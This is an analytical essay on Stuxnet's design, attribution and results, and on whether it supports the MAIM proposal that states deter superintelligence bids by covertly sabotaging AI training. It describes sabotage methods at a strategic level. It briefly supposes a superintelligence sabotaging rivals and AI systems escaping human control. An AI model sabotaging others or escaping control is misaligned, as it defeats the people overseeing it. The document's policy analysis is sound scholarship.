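# Stuxnet as a Model for Sabotaging AI Compute: What It Required, What It Achieved and What Carries Over

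## Stuxnet, Natanz and the idea of repeating it against AI training

Stuxnet is malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, between about 2007 and 2010. Its makers released at least two main versions. Each sent harmful commands through the industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges while showing the plant's operators recordings of normal readings. Journalists citing unnamed officials attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. *Fully Operational* (Zetter, 2025), testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, calls it the first known malicious code built to damage the physical equipment that computers control. Earlier attacks had stolen data or harmed the computers themselves.

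Some strategists now treat Stuxnet as a precedent for sabotaging the computing clusters on which companies train AI models. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, includes covert cyberattack as one of its means. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 457*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, used the heading "AI stuxnet" for an item on fast16, sabotage software about five years older than Stuxnet that degrades certain kinds of scientific work by introducing errors that are hard to find. Clark imagined a superintelligence using such a tool to keep rivals from being created, but a government might use one too.

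### How Natanz enriched uranium

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily enough to power most reactors. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. *How a Centrifuge Works*, by Oelrich and Barzashka, puts the share needed at 3 to 5 percent for a typical power reactor and 80 to 95 percent for a nuclear weapon. A centrifuge separates the two isotopes by their slight difference in weight. Chemistry cannot separate them, because they behave almost identically in reactions.

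The uranium first has to become a gas, so it is combined with fluorine to form uranium hexafluoride, a white solid that turns to vapour with moderate heat. The gas enters the rotor, a tube that spins around its long axis. At Natanz the normal speed was 1,064 turns a second. Inside a spinning rotor the outward force can reach a million times that of gravity. The heavier uranium-238 molecules spend slightly more time near the wall, and the lighter uranium-235 molecules slightly more near the middle. This alone separates them very little, so designers add a slow circulation, for instance by heating one end of the tube, so that gas flows one way along the wall and the other way along the axis. Uranium-238 gradually collects at one end and uranium-235 at the other. Thin pipes draw off a slightly enriched stream and a slightly depleted one.

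One centrifuge handles only a little gas and enriches it only slightly, so plants run centrifuges side by side in groups called stages. Each stage pipes its enriched gas forward to the next and its depleted gas back to the one before, and the whole chain is called a cascade. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, used Iranian television footage and the malware itself to reconstruct the cascade layout at Natanz, which had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with fresh gas entering at stage 10. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found the stage sizes in the malware's code. They ranged from 24 centrifuges at the feed stage down to two at the end where the enriched gas came out. Eighteen cascades made up a module. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) puts the first module, which Iran was still setting up in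 late 2007, at about 2,952 centrifuges.

Natanz mainly made low-enriched uranium (LEU), enriched to about 3.5 percent. Oelrich and Barzashka point out that the same centrifuges can make weapons material if engineers change the piping between them. That possibility alarmed foreign governments.

Natanz used the IR-1 centrifuge, Iran's first-generation model. Langner traces it to a European design of the late 1960s or early 1970s that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan stole, and estimates that it worked at best half as well as it could have in theory. IR-1s broke constantly, so Iran built them faster than they broke and added equipment that kept a cascade running when individual machines failed. Each centrifuge had three shut-off valves and a vibration sensor. If a rotor began to shake, the valves closed, isolating the centrifuge so that a maintenance crew could replace it later.

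All this equipment needed automatic control by programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run things like valves, motors, pumps and cooling units. A PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a short program on the readings and sends out commands. According to Langner's analysis, Natanz used two Siemens models. The larger, the S7-417, handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The smaller S7-315 controlled the drives that set rotor speed. Iran kept its choice of controllers secret even from international inspectors, so what is known about them comes largely from the attack code, which acted only on those two models.

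Engineers loaded programs onto the PLCs from portable computers running Siemens's Step 7 software. They often had to do this at the control cabinet, because the controllers had no outside connection. Natanz was air-gapped, meaning no network linked its protected systems to the internet, but the portable computers crossed that gap whenever somebody carried one in.

Operators in a control room watched a screen that showed the gas pressure in each stage of a cascade and a dot for each centrifuge, green if it was running and grey if the valves had isolated it. Official press photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 show a screen with two grey dots, and nobody in the room seems bothered. The operators knew the state of the machines mainly through the values that the PLCs sent to the screens, so a saboteur could mislead them by making the PLCs send false values. They were also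 so used to broken centrifuges that a few more gave them no reason to suspect an attack.

### Versions and dates

Most of the dates for Stuxnet come from traces in its files. McDonald and colleagues, then at the security company Symantec, collected these traces after identifying the earliest known version.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2005 | Someone registers the control servers that Stuxnet 0.5 later contacts |
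| Early 2006 | Iran breaks the inspectors' seals at Natanz and resumes enrichment |
| November 2007 | An unidentified person submits a copy of Stuxnet 0.5 to a public malware-scanning service |
| 22 June 2009 | The developers compile version 1.001 |
| 1 March and 14 April 2010 | The developers compile versions 1.100 and 1.101 |
| June 2010 | VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, discovers Stuxnet |
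| June 2012 | US newspapers report that the United States and Israel built it |

Stuxnet 0.5 attacked the centrifuges by manipulating valves, while the 1.x versions of 2009 and 2010 changed the rotor speed. Version 0.5 spread only inside Step 7 project files, the folders in which engineers keep PLC programs, so it moved when engineers shared those files. The later versions spread far more aggressively, using several zero-days (software flaws that the maker did not yet know about and so had not fixed).

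Nobody has published a record of the first infection at Natanz. Zetter places it in late 2007, which fits the date of the submitted sample. Participants in the operation later described centrifuges failing mysteriously in 2008. Accounts that begin in 2009 start from the first version analysts knew about. The older version was in the scanning service's collection for more than five years before anyone recognised it.

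Stuxnet was discovered because it had spread outside the plant. Zetter blames developers who grew reckless and gave the later code too many ways to spread. *The New York Times* reported that US officials told President Barack Obama that a programming error had let it leave the plant on an engineer's computer. Langner calls the programming-error story a popular misconception, and suspects that by then the attackers no longer cared much about detection.

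### Who built it, and what remains unacknowledged

The companies that analysed Stuxnet's code could explain how it worked but drew no conclusion about who had written it. The attribution comes from press reports. On 1 June 2012 David Sanger of *The New York Times*, citing participants, described a secret programme code-named Olympic Games. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) is an abridged version of his article, reprinted for a Red Cross casebook on the law of war. According to Sanger, the idea dates from 2006, when President George W. Bush saw few good options on Iran because European allies were split over sanctions and the false claims about Iraqi weapons had left him little credibility in accusing another country. General James Cartwright of the US Strategic Command and intelligence officials proposed a cyberweapon. Sanger reported that the US National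 Security Agency and an Israeli unit wrote it, and that Obama ordered the attacks to continue even after the code had escaped. *The Washington Post*, citing officials, also attributed Stuxnet to US and Israeli experts. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) carried the openings of both stories two days after the first appeared.

The control servers date from November 2005, which does not fit the reported impetus of 2006. An intelligence agency may have begun preparing before anyone took the plan to Bush, or it may have registered the servers for another purpose and reused them. In either case, Iran was still setting up the plant when the earliest known preparations began.

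Neither the United States nor Israel has openly accepted responsibility. When Sanger wrote, the US government had only recently admitted to developing cyberweapons and had never admitted to using one. The US Justice Department investigated the leak behind the story, but by March 2015 the inquiry had stalled amid concern that a prosecution could force the government to confirm the operation in court. Few specialists now doubt the attribution, and the inquiry supports it, since a government has little reason to look for the source of a false story.

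Iran has said only a little more. Ahmadinejad said in 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges, without naming Stuxnet. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier. No government has published the operation's budget, its targets or its own assessment of the damage. Outsiders have had to piece together all three from code, inspectors' reports and anonymous interviews.

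### GPU clusters and training runs

The proposed new target, a cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), works quite differently. Fast networks connect thousands of these AI processors so that they can train one model together. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The processors work through a batch of data, pool their results, adjust the weights slightly and repeat this many thousands of times.

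A training cluster has so many parts that something fails often, and a single failure can halt the run. The training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which work can resume. After a crash, the engineers lose only the computation since the last good checkpoint. PLCs commonly run the pumps, cooling units and power equipment in the building around the cluster, as they ran the valves and drives at Natanz.

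### What a repetition would have to match

If a state wanted to slow a rival's AI project covertly, does Stuxnet show that it could?

Sabotage modelled on Stuxnet would have to slow AI training covertly, which rules out an obvious attack such as a missile strike on a data centre. Stuxnet's makers wanted small, recurring damage that Iran would blame on its own failings. Zetter describes the aim as buying time for diplomacy. One of the people behind the early attacks told Sanger they expected the Iranians to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". The equivalent in AI would be a company whose models keep turning out worse or later than planned, and whose engineers blame their chips, data or code.

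To get that result at Natanz the attackers needed four things:

- **Reconnaissance.** They had to know the plant in detail. Sanger's sources described a preliminary program, a "beacon", that mapped how the computers controlled the centrifuges.
- **A test bed.** This is a working copy of the target on which an attacker tries out an attack beforehand. Langner argues that it must have included a functioning IR-1 cascade with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently.
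- **Target-specific code.** The payload, the part of the malware that does the damage, ran only where it found particular models and numbers of PLCs and other equipment.
- **Physical delivery.** Somebody had to carry the code across the air gap. Zetter writes of an insider who did so secretly, Langner of contractors who had no idea what was on their computers.

Langner thinks that Stuxnet took a state's resources, above all for testing, but that not every successor would. Natanz was a one-off, secret and heavily guarded, whereas power stations and chemical plants buy standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so studying one teaches an attacker a good deal about the next. He also attributes well over half of Stuxnet's development cost to concealment, which an attacker who does not mind being noticed can skip. A covert campaign against AI training would still have to pay for concealment,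 and how much it could save on the rest would depend on whether a GPU cluster is more like Natanz or a power station.

Stuxnet's results are also disputed. Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than it normally lost to breakage. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security judged Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but listed questions it could not answer. Langner cautions that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. People who cite Stuxnet as a precedent stress that it delayed Iran and may have helped to postpone a war. Sceptics respond that two capable states spent years on the operation and the plant still went on enriching uranium. Natanz was enriching uranium to 60 percent in June 2025, when Israel and the United States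 bombed it.

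## The case that covert sabotage can hold back a state programme

Writers began to treat Stuxnet as a precedent within months of its discovery, when nobody outside the operation could say who had built it or how much damage it had done. Farwell and Rohozinski (2011) wrote in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* that for cyber war "the future is now". Shakarian (2011) called it a revolution in military affairs in the subtitle of *Stuxnet*. *Make Worms Not War*, an editorial in the American Jewish newspaper The Forward, marvelled that clever software had won a geopolitical gain that states usually seek through diplomacy or military action.

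Farwell and Rohozinski called Stuxnet a patchwork of techniques that criminals already used, and thought some criminal malware was better hidden. That is hard to reconcile with Langner's later reconstruction, in which the attackers rehearsed on a working cascade. But Farwell and Rohozinski were arguing about strategy. Borrowed code was cheap and made the attackers harder to trace, which would appeal to a government that wanted to damage a nuclear plant without starting a war.

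### Code in place of bombs

In early 2011 many people expected Israel to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. Israeli aircraft had destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian installation in 2007, but each was a single above-ground site, poorly defended and fairly close to Israel. Farwell and Rohozinski pointed out that Iran's sites were much farther away and that Israel probably could not hit all of them in one raid. Iran might retaliate by attacking American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan or by disrupting oil shipments from the Gulf. An attack might also unite a divided country behind Ahmadinejad.

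Malware carried less of this risk. It was less likely to kill civilians, and its makers could deny it. Farwell and Rohozinski did not know what Stuxnet cost but were almost certain it was less than the price of one fighter-bomber. As evidence of its effect, they cited a 23 percent fall in the number of operating centrifuges between mid-2009 and mid-2010, which they said Stuxnet might have caused. They conceded that Iran had disarmed the malware quickly, with free help from security researchers around the world. They concluded that even if the damage was slight, Stuxnet "points to a new way forward", because a better-made successor could do more lasting harm.

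In *In Defense of Stuxnet*, Lewis (2012), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reached a similar verdict but rejected the idea that Stuxnet began a new era. He noted that armed forces had used cyber attacks since the 1990s, and compared such an attack to a fast, long-range missile with a small warhead, though a cyber attack may be harder to trace. The alternatives in Iran were sabotage teams, air strikes, missile strikes or occupation, all of which carried more risk of casualties and escalation. Stuxnet also left Iran no captured pilot to parade through Tehran. Lewis regretted only that it was discovered too soon. He too compared the cost with that of an aircraft, and judged that the code cost far less than one F-16, but this leaves out reconnaissance, testing and delivery.

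Arquilla, in *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?*, treats Stuxnet as preventive force carried out in code. Preventive force is a short, sharp act meant to avoid a war or keep one from spreading, and Arquilla distinguishes it from preventive war, in which a state starts a full war now because it expects a worse one later. Earlier examples of preventive force include the Royal Navy's attacks on Copenhagen in 1801 and 1807, which were meant to keep Danish warships out of Napoleon's hands, and Israel's raid on Osirak. Arquilla thinks Stuxnet may have dissuaded Israel from a similar raid on Iran.

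Arquilla also describes how preventive force can provoke a buildup. Before the First World War, German leaders feared that Britain would do to their fleet what it had done to Denmark's, and this fear made them build faster. After Stuxnet, Iran quadrupled the number of centrifuges it had deployed. Arquilla leaves open whether the operation did more good than harm.

### Kello's "cyber revolution"

Lewis and Arquilla fitted Stuxnet into older kinds of statecraft, but Kello (2013) argued in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* that scholars of international security needed new concepts, because cyberweapons were expanding the range of harm that states can do between peace and war. A government that found sanctions too weak and bombing too dangerous now had an option between the two. In a Belfer Center policy brief the following year, *The Shape of the Cyber Danger*, Kello wrote that Olympic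 Games, for example, had achieved some of the tactical results of a military strike with less risk of a regional war.

Kello accepted that a high-impact cyber operation was expensive, but argued that the attacker's costs mean little unless compared with the defender's. An attacker has to master only its chosen intrusion, while the defender has to guard the whole network against every conceivable one, including attacks through undiscovered flaws and through parts bought from foreign suppliers. Hostile code may also go unnoticed in the network for a long time.

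The political scientist Jon Lindsay disputed much of this in a 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, published as *A Cyber Disagreement*. Kello replied that code had already destroyed hundreds of centrifuges in Iran and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the world's largest oil company. He compared the absence of catastrophic cyberattacks to the absence of nuclear attacks, and suggested that states might be holding back because they feared retaliation.

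Kello's views only partly support using sabotage as a deterrent. In the same reply he granted, for the sake of argument, that code is a poor tool of coercion. He also expected cyberweapons to make relations between states less stable, because a government that finds a spy's software in its networks may mistake it for the start of an attack and strike first.

### Buying time

Stuxnet's defenders say it gave diplomacy time to work. According to Sanger's reporting, as relayed in TheBlaze's *Stuxnet cyberattack was the work of U.S. and Israel* (2012), Obama told aides that if Olympic Games failed, there would be no time for sanctions and negotiation, and Israel might attack Iran and set off a wider conflict. Officials quoted by BusinessTech said the operation was also meant to cover the uncertain period between the Bush and Obama administrations. "It bought us time," one source said. Claims about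 the time gained range from about one year to five.

*The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article that The Christian Science Monitor published after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, found strong reasons to believe that Stuxnet had delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to succeed. It added that nobody would know whether the delay had mattered until governments declassified the files. The agreement came five years after Stuxnet's discovery, so the delay can only partly explain it. The claim about Israel is weaker still. Obama's remark is evidence of what Washington feared, but not of what the Israeli cabinet would have done, and people were still predicting an Israeli strike when Farwell and Rohozinski wrote after the attack.

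Sabotage may also have worked on Iran's leaders by making them doubt their own engineers. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) built a mathematical model of this effect in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*. In the model, a government pursues a project while another state imposes sanctions on it, and it has to judge the project's chances from the results so far. To take invented numbers, if success is worth 100 to the government and sanctions will cost it 30, it should carry on as long as it puts its chances above 30 percent. Hidden sabotage makes the results look worse, so the government lowers its estimate and may quit under sanctions it would otherwise have put up with.

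Sabotage makes a government doubt its own abilities only while the government does not expect it. Once it does, it blames sabotage for some of its bad results, and if it is certain of sabotage the attacker gains nothing. The attacker still cannot stop, because the government would go on blaming sabotage for its failures and become overconfident. At Natanz, the share of centrifuges failing rose from a normal rate of about 10 percent to perhaps more than 20, according to estimates cited in the paper. Managers dismissed scientists and shut down large blocks of machines. The model implies that most of this self-doubt should have lifted after June 2010, when Iran could blame Stuxnet instead.

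The operation's discovery may have put a different kind of pressure on Iran. The Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes* argues that Olympic Games showed the Iranian elite how deeply the United States and Israel had penetrated the programme, and that the two countries had evidently recruited people who worked in it. But the article says nobody knows how far this influenced Iran's decision to negotiate.

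### From Natanz to AI training

The fullest attempt to apply this thinking to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It argues that a state that had superintelligence alone might develop weapons that overturned nuclear deterrence, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would feel threatened in both cases, so the paper predicts that they would disable such a project before it was finished. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

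The project that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They describe a ladder of responses:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training process so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
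4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which the authors think will probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention Stuxnet on the second rung of their escalation ladder, where a single sentence calls quiet degradation "akin to Stuxnet". That sentence refers to what Stuxnet aimed to do and gives no figure for what it achieved. The two are alike because sabotage is easier to hide in an unreliable process, such as running IR-1 centrifuges. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training runs offer similar cover because their results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong.

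*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a rival could covertly hold back a state's AI programme, partly because frontier AI needs expensive hardware in a few very large buildings. Putting a data centre deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total bill into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax" and that powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. They think the threat to a state's survival would give it a motive. If they are right about security, an AI laboratory is an easier target than Natanz, and sabotaging one could cost less than Stuxnet did.

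### Sabotage that does not stop the project

Several critics of MAIM objected that a determined government would carry on despite the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja replied by asking what the threat would still achieve if a government did carry on.

They argue that the government would have to protect its project whether or not an attack came, and that this would take money and effort away from research. If rivals tied their threats to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, the government would have a reason to choose safer ones. Limited attacks would also show that a rival was willing to go further. A government that fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions, which would help other states justify stronger action.

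This is a much easier standard to meet than stopping a programme. It also changes the purpose of sabotage, because an attack can demonstrate resolve only if the target recognises it as an attack, whereas the Stuxnet approach depends on the target blaming itself. Stuxnet could do both only in turn. It secretly hampered the plant until 2010 and served as a warning afterwards. MAIM also requires each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and in Vićić and colleagues' model the target's self-doubt disappears under that condition. Only the direct damage to the training run would remain.

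Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to hold for some years, until states can verify one another's AI projects, and do not claim that it could last indefinitely. Their comparison with Iran also covers more than Stuxnet. They liken MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear efforts, and they wrote this three months after American aircraft bombed Natanz.

### What MAIM describes and what it recommends

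Hendrycks and his co-authors make two separate claims, one descriptive and one normative. The descriptive claim is that MAIM already exists. States can sabotage one another's AI projects and have reason to, and governments that understand this will hesitate to bid for dominance. The normative claim is that states should build on this situation by making the ladder of responses clear to one another, developing more ways to disable AI projects by cyberattack, siting data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and accepting inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics often blame these proposals for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They also suggest that a bid for dominance could itself count as an act of war.

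The advice against fortifying shows how much the two claims differ. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that rivals would read heavy fortification as preparation for a monopoly and attack sooner. Somebody convinced that rivals can easily sabotage AI training might instead conclude that laboratories should improve their defences as fast as possible.

Stuxnet is relevant mainly to the descriptive claim, and only to the part about ability. It is evidence that a state can secretly damage a rival's most closely guarded project, but poor evidence that the prospect of such damage deters anyone, because its makers kept it secret and so could not use it as a threat while it ran.

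### What has to be true about Stuxnet

The case for Stuxnet as a precedent depends on several claims about what happened in Iran:

- Stuxnet reduced the amount of enriched uranium that Natanz produced. Broken centrifuges are not enough if Iran had spares or the plant had capacity to lose.
- The operators went on blaming faulty parts or their own mistakes for long enough that the damage built up. The comparison with quietly degraded AI training depends on this more than on the number of machines destroyed.
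- The whole operation, with its reconnaissance, testing and delivery, was cheap beside the military alternatives.
- Israel would probably have attacked without it, and diplomats made use of the time it gained.
- Iran did not make up the lost ground by expanding faster than it would have done otherwise. The quadrupling that Arquilla reports counts against this unless Iran had planned it anyway.
- Iran's retaliation was mild enough to leave sabotage safer than bombing. Arquilla notes that many experts blame Iran for Shamoon, the malware behind the attack on the Saudi oil industry that Kello cited.
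- Protecting the programme afterwards took money or skilled people away from enrichment. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about the cost of hardening needs this to be true, even if Stuxnet itself caused little delay.

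## The case that Stuxnet showed the limits of cyber weapons

Jon Lindsay, the political scientist who disputed Kello's "cyber revolution", thought the events at Natanz pointed the other way. Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, used Stuxnet to test what he called the Cyber Revolution thesis, which had become influential although hardly anyone had checked it against a real attack. Several former US officials had argued for it, one of them in an article titled "Cyberwar is the New Atomic Age". The thesis makes three claims:

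- The internet gives weak states and groups an advantage over strong ones.
- Attack is becoming easier and defence harder.
- Attackers can stay anonymous, so the threat of punishment no longer deters them.

Lindsay compared these claims with Sanger's reporting, security companies' analyses of the code and inspectors' reports from Natanz. He concluded that Stuxnet supports nearly the opposite of each.

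### Lindsay's case against a cyber revolution

The attackers at Natanz were the stronger side and spent heavily, whereas people who expect cyber weapons to help weak actors usually point to the low price of code. In a 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, Lindsay cited a report that the Bush administration had authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum excludes the staff, equipment and experience that the US and Israeli intelligence services already had, and it may include projects other than Stuxnet. It is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Lewis and others were too optimistic in comparing Stuxnet's cost to that of one aircraft. Lindsay concluded that cyber weapons add a little to the power that strong states already have over weak ones.

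Kello replied that weaker players could still cause a crisis. In 2007 a wave of attacks on Estonia's computer systems led its officials to consider invoking NATO's collective defence clause. Those attacks knocked services offline but broke no machinery, so they are poor evidence that a weak actor could have done what Stuxnet did. The United States and China would have the resources for a similar attack on AI, so the question of whether weaker actors could carry one out matters most for states like Russia, which has a weak AI programme and might want to hold back everyone else's.

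Lindsay argued that people underestimate the work of turning a break-in into a weapon. Iran's defences were poor: the plant relied on default passwords, and its staff had not fixed publicly known software flaws. The attackers still spent years on planning and reconnaissance, and they wrote a payload that made the plant less efficient rather than trying to wreck it. Lindsay inferred that they feared getting caught even by a careless defender. The operation could achieve nothing unless it stayed secret, which limited the damage they could do.

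Kello stressed that an attacker needs only one way in, but most of the work at Natanz lay in making machines fail in a way that looked natural. His reply to Lindsay also includes some evidence for Lindsay's side. Langner told Kello that Iran could have countered the attack by checking its PLC programs with a tool independent of the engineers' computers. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton weighed the costs and benefits of Stuxnet and also found no clear advantage for the attacker.

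Lindsay's inference from the attackers' restraint is weaker. Saboteurs who want the victim to blame itself will keep the damage small whatever the defences, so the payload may have been mild more because of that aim than because the attackers were afraid.

As for anonymity, Lindsay argued that cyberattack is most attractive when deterrence is working. A government turns to hidden code when the likely response deters it from bombing, and it keeps the damage modest in case somebody traces the attack. On this view, fear of Iranian retaliation did restrain the United States and Israel, and left them with a weaker tool. The argument fits the events of June 2025, when both governments were willing to risk open war and used aircraft.

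The United States and China deter each other with nuclear weapons. If Lindsay is right, each has good reason to prefer covert sabotage over missile strikes against the other's AI projects, and to keep any sabotage mild.

Lindsay also doubted that cyberweapons could back up a threat. A government that reveals which flaw it means to exploit gives the target a chance to fix it, while one that reveals nothing may seem to be bluffing. A surprise attack can help an army that immediately follows it with force. Otherwise, he wrote, it doesn't change the balance of power and may invite retaliation, as Japan found after Pearl Harbor.

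He later came to think that both sides had treated Stuxnet too much as a single event. For a public event at the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, he described it as part of two decades of discreet campaigns, and as closer to intelligence work than to war. That makes it harder to attribute any delay in Iran's nuclear program, or the lack of one, to Stuxnet alone.

### Speed, intensity and control

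*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) offers a general explanation of why cyber operations disappoint. Maschmeyer regards them as a form of subversion, in which an attacker secretly exploits weaknesses in an opponent's systems and turns those systems against their owner. He argues that a gain in speed, intensity (how much harm the operation does) or control over the systems and the effects tends to bring losses in the other two.

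An attacker in a hurry has little time to study the target, so the code may do less than planned or something different. Greater harm is harder to hide and usually requires deeper access, which takes longer to get. To keep tight control over the effects, an attacker has to test patiently and keep them modest.

Maschmeyer's evidence comes from the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, but Stuxnet's versions fit his pattern fairly well. The makers of version 0.5 put control ahead of speed. Their code spread only through shared project files and stayed hidden for years, but two years passed between the registration of its control servers and the first known sample.

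The developers of Stuxnet's 1.x versions wanted the code to spread faster, and an antivirus company found it about two months after they compiled the last version. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, probably before the developers compiled the two 2010 versions, and no public evidence links those versions to further losses. The faster spread seems to have exposed the operation while causing little or no extra damage.

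The attackers did keep control over what Stuxnet damaged. The payload checked for particular equipment before it acted, so the code could travel around the world without breaking centrifuges or anything else outside its target. An attacker can therefore lose control over where code spreads without losing control over what it damages, and using a single word for both hides this.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer overlooked several key factors in judging cyber operations to be of limited practical use. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answered that all cyber operations face the trilemma because they depend on secret exploitation, and that they tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is.

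This is a problem for MAIM, which calls for sabotage when the goal is extremely important and urgent. A state that believes its rival is months away from superintelligence needs a large effect soon, and by Maschmeyer's reasoning it would have to accept a high risk of failure or exposure. It could avoid some of the rush by getting access years ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to do so, since preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is part of a cyber command's job even when little is at stake. The attackers would then have to keep that access working while the laboratory replaced its chips and rewrote its software, whereas Iran kept using the same model of centrifuge.

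### Lasting effect and the word "war"

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke focused more on what an attack changes than on how hard it is. He argued that the internet is usually a poor substitute for physical force when a state wants to coerce or conquer. Victims repair the damage, as Iran did when it replaced its centrifuges and continued enriching uranium, so an attack shifts the balance of power only if the attacker uses the time before the repair for something else.

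A temporary loss can matter more in a race, however, because a few months' delay might decide which of two closely matched states wins. Gartzke's point then becomes a question of how the attacker uses the time. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use it for verification.

In his 2013 book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, Thomas Rid argued that an act of war has to be violent, or at least potentially so, and has to serve a political purpose by coercing the enemy. He classed the known cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion instead. This does little to weaken the case for MAIM, whose supporters also call their proposal sabotage. Rid's scrutiny of supposed precedents is more useful. Lindsay notes that Rid found little to corroborate the well-known story that the CIA blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 by planting faulty software, although an explosion that large should have had plenty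 of witnesses.

### The same doubts about AI

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raised similar doubts about MAIM in the month that MAIM appeared. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, draws partly on that commentary. It compares MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff that inspired MAIM's name, and lists seven conditions that make MAD work.

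| Condition in nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's view of AI |
|---|---|
| A missile launch is a clear red line | Progress is gradual, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| Each side can see an attack coming | States may hide projects, and rivals may misjudge how dangerous they are |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could make attacks very hard to trace |
| The means to retaliate survive a first strike | Unclear |
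| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild or move its training elsewhere |
| Nobody easily loses control of the weapons | AI systems might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching device. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a threatening project before it succeeds, rather than striking back after an attack as it would under MAD, so it needs no forces that could survive a first strike. They added that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of losing a project may deter a government regardless of who would sabotage it.

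The reply about retaliation is sound, but the more MAIM's supporters stress how it differs from the Cold War, the less they can use the Cold War as evidence that MAIM would be stable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first. MAIM, by contrast, makes the first strike central.

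Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on attribution covers only part of what they want sabotage to do. The prospect of losing a project can deter a state even if the attacker is unknown. But they also want states to use limited attacks to communicate their growing discomfort, and a government cannot respond to a message if it does not know who sent it. If it guesses wrong, it may punish a state that did nothing.

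#### Knowing when to act

MAIM requires a rival to notice a dangerous project in time. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state approaches superintelligence in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that governments will find it harder to observe one another's progress than the MAIM paper admits.

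Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion. David Abecassis had objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, but they respond that most projections allow months to years. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. For example, US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive an attack would have to be.

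The example shows that a vague threat can deter, but an attack on a power grid is obvious to everybody. A company may move gradually from AI-assisted research to fully automated research, and an outsider would need very good spies to see it. Hendrycks and Khoja's plan for inspections would help, but until states agree to it, their reply leaves most of this objection unanswered.

#### Reasons to stop

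Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether the threat gives a government any reason to stop. A state goes without superintelligence whether it gives up its project or an attack stops it. If a government thinks an attack has a 60 percent chance of stopping its project, the project still has a 40 percent chance of surviving if the government carries on. Carrying on therefore looks better than giving in, unless an attack would do the state some harm beyond ending the project.

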